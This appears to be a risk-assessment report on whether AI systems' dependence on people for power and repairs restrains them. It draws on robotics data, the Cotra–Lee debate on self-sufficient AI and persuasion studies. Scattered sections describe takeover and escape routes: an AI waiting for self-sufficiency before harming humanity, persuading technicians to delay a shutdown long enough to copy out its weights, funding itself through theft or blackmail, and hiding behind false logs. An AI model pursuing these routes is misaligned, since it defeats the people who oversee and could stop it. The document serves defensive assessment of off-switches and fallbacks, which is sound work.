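These systems work around a broken machine without repairing it. *SIGMA* (2025), an account of a training cluster built from new hardware, reports that automation handled most incidents and that engineers rarely had to step in. Server repair times still depended mainly on when an outside company could service the chips.

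Keeping the machines running could take a lot of physical work. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, estimates that a data center in orbit would need about 70 repairs a year per megawatt for parts that fail or wear out. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site would need about 19 repairs a day. A data center on the ground has different equipment and isn't exposed to the radiation in orbit, so these figures give only a rough sense of scale.

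Robots do very little of this work today. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), drawing on reporting by WIRED, says Meta is testing robots that swap network cables, restart servers, reseat loose parts and cut power to equipment. One device already in use presses a computer's power button on remote command. Techstrong IT reports that Meta has found robots unsuitable for some harder jobs, including the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems.

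Data center operators have mostly described plans. Eric Xu, a senior robotics manager at Meta, has named faster incident response, environmental monitoring and preventive maintenance as long-term goals, though the company declined to comment on the specific trials, tbreak reports. Google's Ranganathan said that robots could play a role in moving racks and in "monitoring or repairing and servicing" equipment, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Google tests robots for managing data center hard drives and equipment*. The claim that robots could take over 80 percent of the work at Meta comes from one worried employee, according to TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*. Angelo (2026), in *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece*, describes robot dogs at some of the largest American sites, but they are guards and don't repair anything.

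Companies can also make the job easier for robots. In September 2025, SoftBank announced a server rack without cables so that a robot can replace a faulty server, Robotics and Automation News reported. The robots would still need a supply of working servers.

Many failures need only a restart, so even simple automation such as a remote power switch might keep an unattended site running well past the first three months. The switch might end some of the outages that engineers had to end on Delta, but it could not refill a fuel tank or replace a worn-out pump. An assessor should therefore ask the operator what the longest period is that the site has run without anyone touching its equipment, and what ended it.

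## Estimating when machines could replace the people

The upkeep restraint ends once machines can refuel and repair a data center and make its spare parts. Well-informed people disagree by decades about when that will be.

### What self-sufficiency would take

In January 2026, Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed self-sufficient AI as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence". Self-sufficient AI is a population of AI systems that, with its supporting machines and industry, could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The definition depends on what exists as well as on what AI could do. AI that could run power plants through robots would not be self-sufficient if people still ran the plants and nobody had built the robots.

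With hardware like today's, the systems would have to do at least the following without people:

- keep power plants and the grid running, and build new ones
- mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips
- maintain the buildings that hold the chips, and construct more
- make the robots for all this work, and repair them when they break

At first the systems could fit more copies of themselves onto the same chips by making their models smaller or their code more efficient, but Cotra expects those gains to run out. Over longer periods the systems would need new sources of raw materials, protection against geomagnetic storms, and ways to cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry.

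The upkeep restraint could fail well before robots can do everything on this list. It would already be weak if robots could refuel a site, repair its pumps and replace failed parts from a large stockpile, because most of the chips could last for years. The chip factory is probably the hardest item, but a system could also do without it for longest.

Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, later described three thresholds for any sector of the economy. A sector reaches adequacy when machines alone can produce something, however slowly and badly. It reaches parity when taking away the AI would slow it more than taking away the people, and supremacy when taking away the people would speed it up. No major sector has reached even adequacy. Farm machinery has greatly increased what each farmer can grow, but it cannot produce food without farmers. Self-sufficient AI roughly corresponds to adequacy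 for the whole chain that produces and runs AI, so a high percentage of automated work is poor evidence that self-sufficiency is close.

### Ten years or fifty

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots for years. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and elsewhere says it might come within five. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 percent.

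Lee says twenty years is the earliest date that sounds plausible, so his probability for the next ten years might be about 2 percent. An assessor who trusts Lee and Cotra equally would average that with Cotra's 50 percent and get 26 percent. An assessor who gave Lee four times Cotra's weight would still get almost 12 percent, which is too high for a safety plan that assumes people will be indispensable until the 2070s.

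*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) gives an older and even longer estimate. It lists 21 technologies that AI would need to survive without people and concludes that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century at current technology levels. Yamakawa got the difficulty ratings by asking language models, including ChatGPT and Gemini, to score each technology from 1 to 5, so the list is more useful than the time estimate.

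### Hands and brains

Lee's first reason for expecting a long wait is the human hand, which has many touch sensors and moves very precisely. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* estimates that the hand can move in roughly 20 to 27 independent ways. Most robot hands have far fewer, because many of their joints can move only together. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that engineers lack even the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot on it. One reply is that robots could use different senses, as driverless cars use lasers and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes.

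Cotra suspects that robots' software is a bigger problem than their bodies. One way to test this is to see whether a robot that fails on its own succeeds when a person steers it. If it does, its body was good enough and its software was at fault. Understanding AI (2026), Lee's own newsletter, describes two examples that support Cotra's view. Tesla's humanoid robots served drinks at an event in 2024, apparently while people controlled them remotely. And when the company Physical Intelligence taught a robot to turn a sock inside out, people first steered the robot through the task successfully 176 times.

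The robot that learned from those demonstrations did much worse than the people who gave them. Physical Intelligence attempted a list of 15 household tasks, such as opening doors and peeling an orange, and demonstrated ten of them within three and a half months. Its robots succeeded 52 percent of the time and usually took four to ten times as long as a person. The roboticist who wrote the list released a harder one in January 2026, with tasks such as making a bed and hammering a nail. By September, nobody appeared to have announced a solution to any of them.

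But robots' ability to learn is improving quickly. In August 2026 the company Generalist said its newest model could do a new task after one human demonstration, and Skild AI soon made the same claim for tasks up to ten minutes long. These are company demonstrations, but they address the main bottleneck Epoch AI identified early in 2026, that robots rarely transfer a skill to new objects and places.

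Epoch AI graded robots on specific tasks, some of which resemble data center upkeep. Robots that pick and move varied items in a warehouse were in commercial use, with reliability above 99 percent. Robots that connect cables inside a computer case still had "significant limits" even in the laboratory, and none had attempted the whole job. In easier settings, one system inserted four kinds of connector without a failure but took 27 seconds for each. The battery maker CATL claimed that humanoid robots plugged connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99 percent reliability.

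A robot that gets each step of a repair right 99 percent of the time would complete a 50-step repair only 61 percent of the time, unless it could notice and correct its mistakes. At 99.9 percent per step, it would succeed 95 percent of the time.

Some specialists doubt that robots' hands are good enough, as well as their software. In Instrumental's *Humanoids are Hitting the Factory Floor. Is the Technology There?*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg says that humanoids will not be ready in five years and "probably not in 10". An engineer in the same article calls hardware the limiting factor. The remote-control examples show that current hands can do some household chores, but not that they could service a lithography machine.

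### Robots that break down

Lee considers durability as important as dexterity. A human body can work for decades, whereas a prototype robot may need repair after a few days. Better hands could make robots less durable, because each added joint brings parts that wear and drift out of adjustment (CleanTechnica, 2025).

The Unitree G1, one of the most common humanoid robots, overheats. According to Understanding AI, it now works for five to 15 minutes before it needs ten minutes to cool down, so it can work between 33 and 60 percent of the time. A year or two ago, five minutes of carrying a light box could require half an hour of cooling. The G1 is a cheap robot, and other makers' robots may overheat less.

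Other faults appear only after long use. Some of Agility Robotics' humanoids began to fall over when they crouched, because a circuit board in the leg had flexed over thousands of steps until a cable came loose. Straightening the leg pushed the cable back in, which made the fault hard to find.

Agility's filing with the US securities regulator is the best public evidence on upkeep costs. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, reports that a customer would pay about $200,000 for the next model, $20,000 to install it and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Over the assumed five-year life, that comes to $400,000, 45 percent of it for software and maintenance. Agility's robots have logged 65,000 working hours at nine sites, equivalent to one robot running day and night for a little over seven years. That is too little to establish that a typical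 robot lasts five years.

A self-sufficient fleet would also have to do its own repairs. If a robot works for *m* days between breakdowns, and each repair takes other robots *r* days of labor, the fleet spends a share

*r* / *m*

of its labor on repairing itself. Suppose a breakdown would take a human technician one day to fix, and robots are seven times slower, which is within the range of three to ten times that Epoch AI gives. Then *r* is 7. A fleet whose robots break down once a year would spend about 2 percent of its labor on repairs. If they broke down every week, it would spend all of it, and no robot would have time to look after a power plant.

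People do this work today. A Japanese company has developed an "ambulance" for repairing humanoid robots on the spot (James, 2026, *Japanese company develops a humanoid robot 'ambulance' for on-the-spot repairs*).

### Why working machines spread slowly

Lee's favorite example is Starship's wheeled sidewalk robot, which delivers food at four miles an hour. Six years before the debate, he wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but most sidewalks still have no robots. He isn't sure why, but suspects some combination of repair costs, human labor and thin profits.

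Driverless cars are a better-documented case. In 2015 the head of Google's self-driving project said he wanted to ensure that his 11-year-old son would never need a driving license. Ford promised to mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021. Google's project became Waymo, which by September 2026 offered public rides in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). That month Waymo gave about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California, where its cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

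Recent figures give less reason to expect slow progress. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported in October that Waymo had about 4,000 cars and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, which would mean doubling the fleet every six months. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) adds an intermediate target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which leaves little more than two months for the first doubling. Waymo could easily miss these targets, but they suggest that growth can be fast even when a machine has taken a long time to become reliable.

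The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins wrote in 2026 that robot manipulation feels like self-driving cars did in 2015. If manipulation also took eleven years to reach the stage Waymo is at now, it would get there in about 2037. Robots would then handle objects well in limited settings with human support, which is still some way short of running mines and chip factories. Progress could be faster if AI does much more of the engineering in the next eleven years than it did in the last eleven, as it may, and Cotra's forecast depends on AI doing so.

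### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault, and much of this knowledge exists only in their heads.

Cotra replies that AI companies will have trained systems on this knowledge before any such disaster, because automating the work is profitable. Cotra also argues that future systems may learn well enough to begin with only the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

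The strength of the first reply depends on how much of the technicians' work is recorded. Their knowledge gradually moves into files if they work with AI assistants that log every adjustment and its result, but not if they turn a dial and tell nobody. Physics limits the second reply, because a wafer takes the same time to process however clever the experimenter is. If a trial takes a month and a fault needs 50 trials one after another, finding the right settings takes more than four years. A better learner would need fewer trials and could run some of them in parallel if it had spare machines.

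Chip factories may also be unusually rewarding to automate. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that a chip has many upstream suppliers, some of which offer much less reward for automation. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the work at these suppliers, much as one language model now does many kinds of office work that nobody automated separately.

### The last worker

Cotra expects strong commercial pressure to automate chip production, because AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities exist. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable but questions whether robots would speed them up, since he assumes the routine work there is mostly automated already.

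His better argument is that it is often cheapest to buy a simple machine that does 95 to 99 percent of a job and hire a person for the rest. Agility assumes that a warehouse worker costs $30 an hour, or $60,000 for a year of 2,000 hours. A company that has cut a hundred such jobs to one saves almost $6 million a year. Replacing the last person would save only another $60,000 a year, and that person probably does the work that is hardest to automate.

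The difference in cost between a robot and a worker can be small. In *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, Minevich (2026) calculates from Agility's figures that the robot is cheaper than a worker only if it runs for more than about 2,700 hours a year. The article also cites a JPMorgan estimate that it currently takes two humanoids to match one worker. At that rate, each robot would have to run for more than 5,300 hours a year, or about 15 hours every day, to be cheaper.

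So profit alone gives companies good reason to automate most of the chain but little reason to automate the rest. This could change if demand elsewhere made general-purpose robots cheap, since a company might then replace its last worker without paying for special development. An AI system or a government that wanted production to continue without people might also automate the rest at a loss.

### Routes that don't need humanoids

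The debate is mostly about robots of steel and plastic, but Cotra doesn't want to assume the machines would be built that way. She can imagine that AI systems far more intelligent than people could direct laboratory research that leads to small, self-replicating, partly biological machines. In her January post, she suggests that the hardware might eventually resemble bacteria, growing from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

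Lee accepts that enough clever AI would probably find a way to replace people, but thinks it might take decades. He compares the human body to a bird. Airplanes outperform birds in several ways, yet nobody can build a machine that lands on a branch and is as energy-efficient as a bird. Building a finger that heals after a cut may likewise require technology that engineers don't have.

There is almost no evidence for estimating when a breakthrough could let machines replace people. Data on robot shipments can't predict one, and it might come with little warning. An assessor should treat a breakthrough as a separate possibility and not take a year of slow shipments as proof that people have more time.

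### From thousands of robots to millions

Analysts disagree about how many humanoids exist. For 2025, Counterpoint Research reported 16,000 installations in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, while Omdia counted just over 13,000 (Fortune, 2026). For the first half of 2026, TechNode (2026) reports about 19,100 and Counterpoint Research (2026) more than 22,000, while a Chinese industry body counted over 40,000 from China alone (Tao and Zhang, 2026). Counterpoint's latest figures are more than 16,000 for the third quarter (Vedomosti, 2026) and over 38,000 for the first nine months (Infox.ru, 2026).

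Counterpoint projects more than 50,000 robots for the whole year. Suppose output doubles every year after that and each robot lasts five years. The working stock in any year is then that year's output plus the output of the previous four years.

| Year | Output, doubling yearly | Working stock if robots last five years | Working stock if they last one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
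| 2028 | 200,000 | 350,000 | 200,000 |
| 2030 | 800,000 | 1.6 million | 800,000 |
| 2032 | 3.2 million | 6.2 million | 3.2 million |
| 2034 | 12.8 million | 24.8 million | 12.8 million |
| 2036 | 51.2 million | 99.2 million | 51.2 million |

Cotra and Lee both think that an AI civilization would need millions of bodies. On this trend, there would be about three million robots in 2031 and nearly 100 million in 2036, when Cotra's ten years end. The exact number needed has little effect on the date, because the number of robots would double every year. Needing two robots to replace each worker would add one year, and needing ten times as many robots would add 3.3 years.

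Market forecasters expect somewhat slower growth than yearly doubling. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts more than 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030, compared with 800,000 in the table. Berg Insight forecasts 26 million a year by 2040, according to AZoRobotics' *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040* (2026). Yearly doubling would reach that level in 2035.

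The calculation is weak because it counts all humanoid robots, and most of today's do little useful work. Counterpoint found that more than 60 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research and data collection. Manufacturing accounted for 13 percent and warehousing for 5 percent, or about 4,000 robots together. TechNode's source puts industrial and commercial uses above 70 percent, but "commercial" could include entertainment, such as dancing at a shopping center.

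Much of the demand may also be artificial. The Economist's *China will struggle to make money from humanoid robots* reports that up to 70 percent of the humanoids made in China in the first half of 2026, or around 13,000, may have gone to training centers. About four-fifths of these centers have state backing. In them, people act out jobs such as pouring coffee while robots copy them. An eight-hour day yields three hours of usable data, and by one estimate, training a versatile robot will take 100 million hours. If the 13,000 robots trained every day and pooled their data, they would need seven years to produce that many usable hours, or 2.6 years if the estimate also counts unusable hours. The Economist thinks a commercial market is unlikely to emerge this decade.

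The trend would therefore break if governments had bought enough robots for training and private customers still had no use for them. Cost could also break it. The 51 million robots in the table's last year would cost about $760 billion at 100,000 yuan (roughly $15,000) each, and $10 trillion at the price of Agility's next model. Short working lives would be another obstacle, because a fleet of ten million robots needs two million replacements a year if each lasts five years, but ten million if each lasts one.

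Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate a steady doubling if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough. Lee replied that manufacturing growth and falling costs are predictable once they start, but that progress in reliability is not. Ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99 percent of situations correctly, and nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99 percent. The table is best read as evidence that factories could probably make enough robots within about ten years, if the robots were worth buying.

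### How many people would still have to help

Long before an AI population can do without people entirely, it might need only a few of them, and those few might need no special skills. Cotra thinks these weaker milestones will probably matter more for policy than full self-sufficiency.

The need for human experts may be the first restraint to disappear. Cotra describes workers wearing head cameras and earpieces through which an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks that, if people were willing, AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could affordably replace everyone. The engineers who keep a power plant running would then be replaceable, because the AI could instruct almost anybody to do their work.

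The second milestone is a drop in the number of people that AIs depend on. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and she finds it plausible that, with millions of robots, the number could fall to thousands. Lee disagrees. Because the jobs that are hard to automate are scattered across the world, he thinks the total would be more like tens of millions, though he isn't sure of the figure. If a mine in Chile supplies an essential material, somebody has to be there to do the 1 percent of the work that its machines can't.

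We can put rough numbers on Lee's point. A week has 168 hours and a working week about 40, so it takes 4.2 people to keep one post staffed day and night. A thousand people could cover fewer than 240 posts, 10,000 could cover about 2,400, and tens of millions could cover several million. Cotra's figure therefore requires a very compact supply chain, or robots reliable enough that people can travel between sites and fix problems as they arise. A system that only had to keep a few data centers running for several years might manage with a much shorter supply chain than one that had to grow forever.

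| Who still has to help | How much the need for people protects |
|---|---|
| Tens of millions, many of them experts | Strongly, because a system would need the cooperation of whole industries |
| Tens of millions following instructions | Somewhat less, because the system can replace individuals who refuse |
| Thousands following instructions | Weakly, because a small group might be enough |
| Nobody | Not at all |

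Cotra worries most about the third row, because a system might find a few thousand people who would work for it willingly or under threat. Nobody knows how close that point is. She would like researchers to map the whole chain of AI production, count the people each step needs, and track the total each year.

### Signs that would move the date

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch over the next two or three years. Cotra wants graphs of how good robot hands are and how many humanoids factories produce. If general-purpose robots stopped improving, she would move her forecast for the robot route later. Lee would move his forecast earlier if humanoids became cheap and easy to repair, even if their hands were clumsy, because people could redesign other machines with bigger knobs.

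Cotra and Lee disagree about specialized robots. Cotra sees any automation that takes over more of the chain as a sign of progress toward self-sufficiency. Lee thinks fixed machines could spread rapidly while still relying on people to load and repair them, so he considers humanoid robots working in ordinary jobs a more important sign. An assessor can use both views by asking, for each step in the chain, how much of the work machines do and how long the step would continue if nobody came in. Only the second answer bears on the upkeep restraint.

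### Outliving people and overpowering them

Cotra connects self-sufficiency with human extinction because AI systems that killed everyone before being able to maintain themselves would soon stop running. A system that understood this and wanted to keep running would have a strong reason to wait until it could maintain itself.

An AI system's reliance on people for maintenance protects them only if the system cares about its own future and judges it correctly. An agent that breaks a restraint to finish a task by Monday may not care whether anyone will be around to repair its server next year. It could also overestimate how well its robots would manage without people. An AI system must be self-sufficient to outlive humanity, but it could do catastrophic harm without surviving the result.

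A system also doesn't need to be self-sufficient to gain lasting power. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while people still did essential physical jobs. Human rulers have always depended on others to grow their food, and many held power for decades. AI systems might also use human workers to build the industry that would eventually replace those workers, perhaps without the workers knowing what it was for. Cotra therefore warns against waiting for an obviously self-sufficient AI before putting safeguards in place.

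## Asking whether people would withhold power and repair

A system's dependence on people for power and repair restrains it only if enough of them would refuse to help at the same time. They might keep helping because they don't know anything is wrong, the system has persuaded them, someone pays them, or they have come to depend on the system.

### Refusing together

One person with access can cut the power inside a building, but upkeep stops only if almost everyone who could provide it refuses. Suppose a site needs ten technicians and 1,000 people could do the work. If 98 percent of them refuse, 20 remain, which is still twice as many as the site needs.

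Refusal works better when there are few suppliers. If each of *n* suppliers independently refuses with probability *q*, the chance that they all refuse is *q*<sup>*n*</sup>. At *q* = 0.9, this chance is 90 percent for one supplier, 35 percent for ten, and about 0.5 percent for fifty. Grid power may come from a single utility, but many companies sell diesel, and any one of them with enough trucks could keep the generators running.

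Suppliers also face a coordination problem. If a contract is worth $1 million a year and a rival would take it immediately, a company that refuses to supply the site loses the money and the site keeps running. Each company may wait for the others to refuse first, even if all of them want the site to stop. An advance agreement or an order from a government with the authority to give one would help, but both depend on working communications. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society can keep its equipment and expertise and still lose the ability to mobilize them.

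### People who don't know

The meter readings a utility sees and the work orders a repair company sees look the same whether or not the customer has lost control of its AI. In the Brown white paper's example, false logs convinced the firm that its agent was working normally, so the firm had no reason to stop paying for power and repairs. OpenAI's security team made a similar mistake before the Hugging Face attack when it repaired a service without knowing about the wider problem with the agents.

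This kind of help can end quickly once someone credible warns the suppliers. An operator should therefore keep a list of suppliers and a way to reach them that doesn't depend on the system's network.

### What persuasion can do

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed the position by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

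The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, each did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows the average change in agreement, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

| Persuader | Change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
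| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The information didn't have to be true. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

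In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. But five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on a new donation was undetectable after about four and a half months.

All these conversations were openly about the disputed issue. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot argues covertly during ordinary use. They gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to a chatbot they had built. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The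 others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion changed support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation changed it by 21. The 1-point change is too small to distinguish from zero, although a finer three-question scale did detect a slight effect. The effect was small partly because the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject. Even those who did changed their views much less than people in the open conversation, probably because a passing mention is a weak argument.

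An AI might have enough chances to persuade the technicians at a data center. A technician who uses an AI assistant for repairs talks with it about them all day, and the system needs to persuade only a few technicians, whereas a political campaign needs a large share of voters. But Velez and colleagues found that participants rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A technician who suspected the assistant of bias could report it.

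Some purposes also require persuasion to last longer than others. An argument for delaying a shutdown has to work for only a few hours, long enough to send a three-terabyte model over a one-gigabit-per-second link. To keep a workforce loyal for years, the system would have to keep renewing the effect, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would do that.

Neither study tested whether an AI could persuade people to keep supplying it, against instructions and at some risk to themselves, after officials had warned them that it was dangerous. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is very different. The studies also didn't test groups who could discuss the decision. A technician might trust an assistant that has given good advice for two years more than a stranger in an experiment, but a colleague on the same shift might disagree.

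A site could limit the AI to short, slow messages to the staff who control power and repairs. This would remove much of the AI's measured advantage, but it would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion debater. It would probably help more to require a second person, who hasn't spoken to the AI, to approve any delay in a shutdown.

### People who are paid

Most people who keep a data center running don't need persuading, because it is their job. A 100-megawatt site running all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours of electricity, worth about $70 million at an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour. A utility that cut off the site would lose more than $190,000 a day in sales.

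An AI outside its owner's control would need its own money. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) speculate that a future AI could imitate North Korea, which has stolen billions of dollars through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. They add that it might use private information to blackmail or manipulate its opponents.

Monthly payments can keep people cooperating for longer than a single conversation can. But payments also give defenders a way to intervene. Banks can freeze accounts, and a company that did routine business with the system one day may refuse the next if it could be prosecuted for helping.

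### People who can't afford to stop

The most difficult case is one in which people know about the danger and want to stop the system, but decide that they can't manage without it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how this could happen. Companies that refuse to rely on AI fall behind those that do, and once AI sets the pace, everyone needs more of it to keep up. People hand over each task to save time or money, so AI goes from writing emails to running departments and supply chains without having to seize anything. Eventually, essential services depend on it and people have lost the skills to take over, so switching it off would cause immense harm, as switching off the power grid would.

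Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an organization may keep the legal right to stop a system, and physical access to its machines, but find both increasingly hard to use because it has no workable alternative. They therefore recommend asking whether people could reverse the arrangement in practice.

A simple calculation shows how dependence weakens an off-switch. Suppose stopping a system costs *C*, and continuing to run it would cause harm *H* if an alarm is genuine. Stopping is worthwhile when the probability that the alarm is genuine is greater than

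*C* / *H*.

If *H* is $1 billion and stopping the system costs $1 million, people should stop it once the probability of harm reaches 0.1 percent. If they rely on it so heavily that stopping costs $200 million, they should wait until the probability reaches 20 percent. The threshold rises further when the harm falls mostly on others. A company that expected to bear only a quarter of the harm would compare $200 million with $250 million and wait until the probability reached 80 percent.

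Few early warnings are that certain. A company in this position could have a perfectly good switch and never use it in time.

### Seven months to remove one supplier

The US military's break with Anthropic is a recent example of a government moving to withdraw an AI system it relied on. The military used Claude to analyze intelligence, partly through a data platform called Maven. Anthropic insisted on contract terms restricting the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon rejected the terms and, in February 2026, designated the company a supply-chain risk. President Trump gave the military six months to phase out Claude, which was already widely embedded in military and national security platforms (Fortune, 2026).

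The military reportedly kept using Claude in the Iran war despite a federal ban (Ticong, 2026, *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*). In June, federal agencies were asking for Anthropic's newer Mythos model (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*). On September 10, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

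In early October, more than a month after the deadline, Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. Citing the BBC, 정 (2026) attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*.

The Pentagon could stop using Claude without anyone's permission, but it needed replacements, which took about seven months to install. By contrast, the government had gotten Anthropic to withdraw its newest models in one afternoon in June.

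The orderly replacement took seven months. The military could surely have stopped using Claude much faster if it had believed the model was dangerous, but it would have had to do without some of its intelligence tools for a while, during a war. Michael said the change had "been great" and that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

The military also replaced one AI with others, which is easier than doing without AI. One official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, where they couldn't build AI agents or connect AI to email. This is one person's estimate, but a twelvefold difference would make people reluctant to give up the better tool.

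### Keeping an alternative

Sienicki and Sienicki say that independent fallback systems, people who still have the necessary skills, and tested procedures make stopping cheaper. In the earlier calculation, a fallback that cut the cost of stopping from $200 million to $20 million would lower the threshold from 20 percent to 2 percent.

Competition discourages companies from paying for fallbacks they rarely use, as *Superintelligence Strategy* implies, but they still pay for some. Data centers buy diesel generators that stand idle for most of the year, because an outage would cost more than the generators do.

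Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, and that the main remedy was to have several. Having several helps when one supplier has a problem, but a second AI service may not be independent of the first. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages at nearly the same time. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that nobody had confirmed a common cause, although an outage at a computing center in Memphis affected Grok and other companies that use the center.

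Even a small overlap in what causes two services to fail can greatly increase the time both are down. If each is down 1 percent of the time and their failures are independent, both will be down at once for about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each service's downtime comes from a shared cause, that rises to more than nine hours. Two models with similar training might also share a dangerous fault, and switching from one to the other would not remove it.

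Skills need upkeep too. Suppose 50 employees know how to do a job without AI, 20 percent of the staff leave each year, and their replacements learn only the AI-assisted method. After five years, about 16 of the original 50 are left, and they may be badly out of practice. The organization could prevent this by having every new employee do the job unaided for a few weeks and repeating the exercise each year.

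A shutdown drill measures how quickly the machines stop. Organizations that use the system need a different exercise, in which they turn it off for an hour at a quiet time, and later for a whole day, and record which work stops. Accidental outages provide some of the same information without a planned shutdown. A company that relied on one of the services affected on September 3 could have learned a lot by writing down what its staff couldn't do that morning.

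### What to ask each group

An assessor should find out who would have to act, what they would lose by doing so, and when they last practiced. The assessor should ask these people directly, because a manager may not know what a fuel supplier or a night-shift technician would do.

| Who would have to act | What it could cost them | What they should have practiced |
|---|---|---|
| Technicians at the site | Their pay or their jobs | Cutting the power while the system reports that all is well |
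| The data center's operator | A customer's rent, and a lawsuit if the alarm is false | Stopping one customer's machines without the customer's help |
| The utility and fuel suppliers | Revenue from the site | Confirming a warning and stopping supply on the same day |
| Repair companies | Their service contracts | Withholding parts and staff together |
| Organizations that use the system | Lost work until the fallback takes over | Working for a full day without it |

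It also helps to ask each group how certain of danger they would need to be before acting. If a hospital would give up the system only at a 50 percent chance of danger, and monitoring rarely justifies an estimate above 10 percent, the hospital will probably keep using it through an emergency. A better backup would lower the hospital's threshold, as would a promise from the government or an insurer to cover losses from a false alarm, since people who would have to pay for a mistaken shutdown have good reason to wait.
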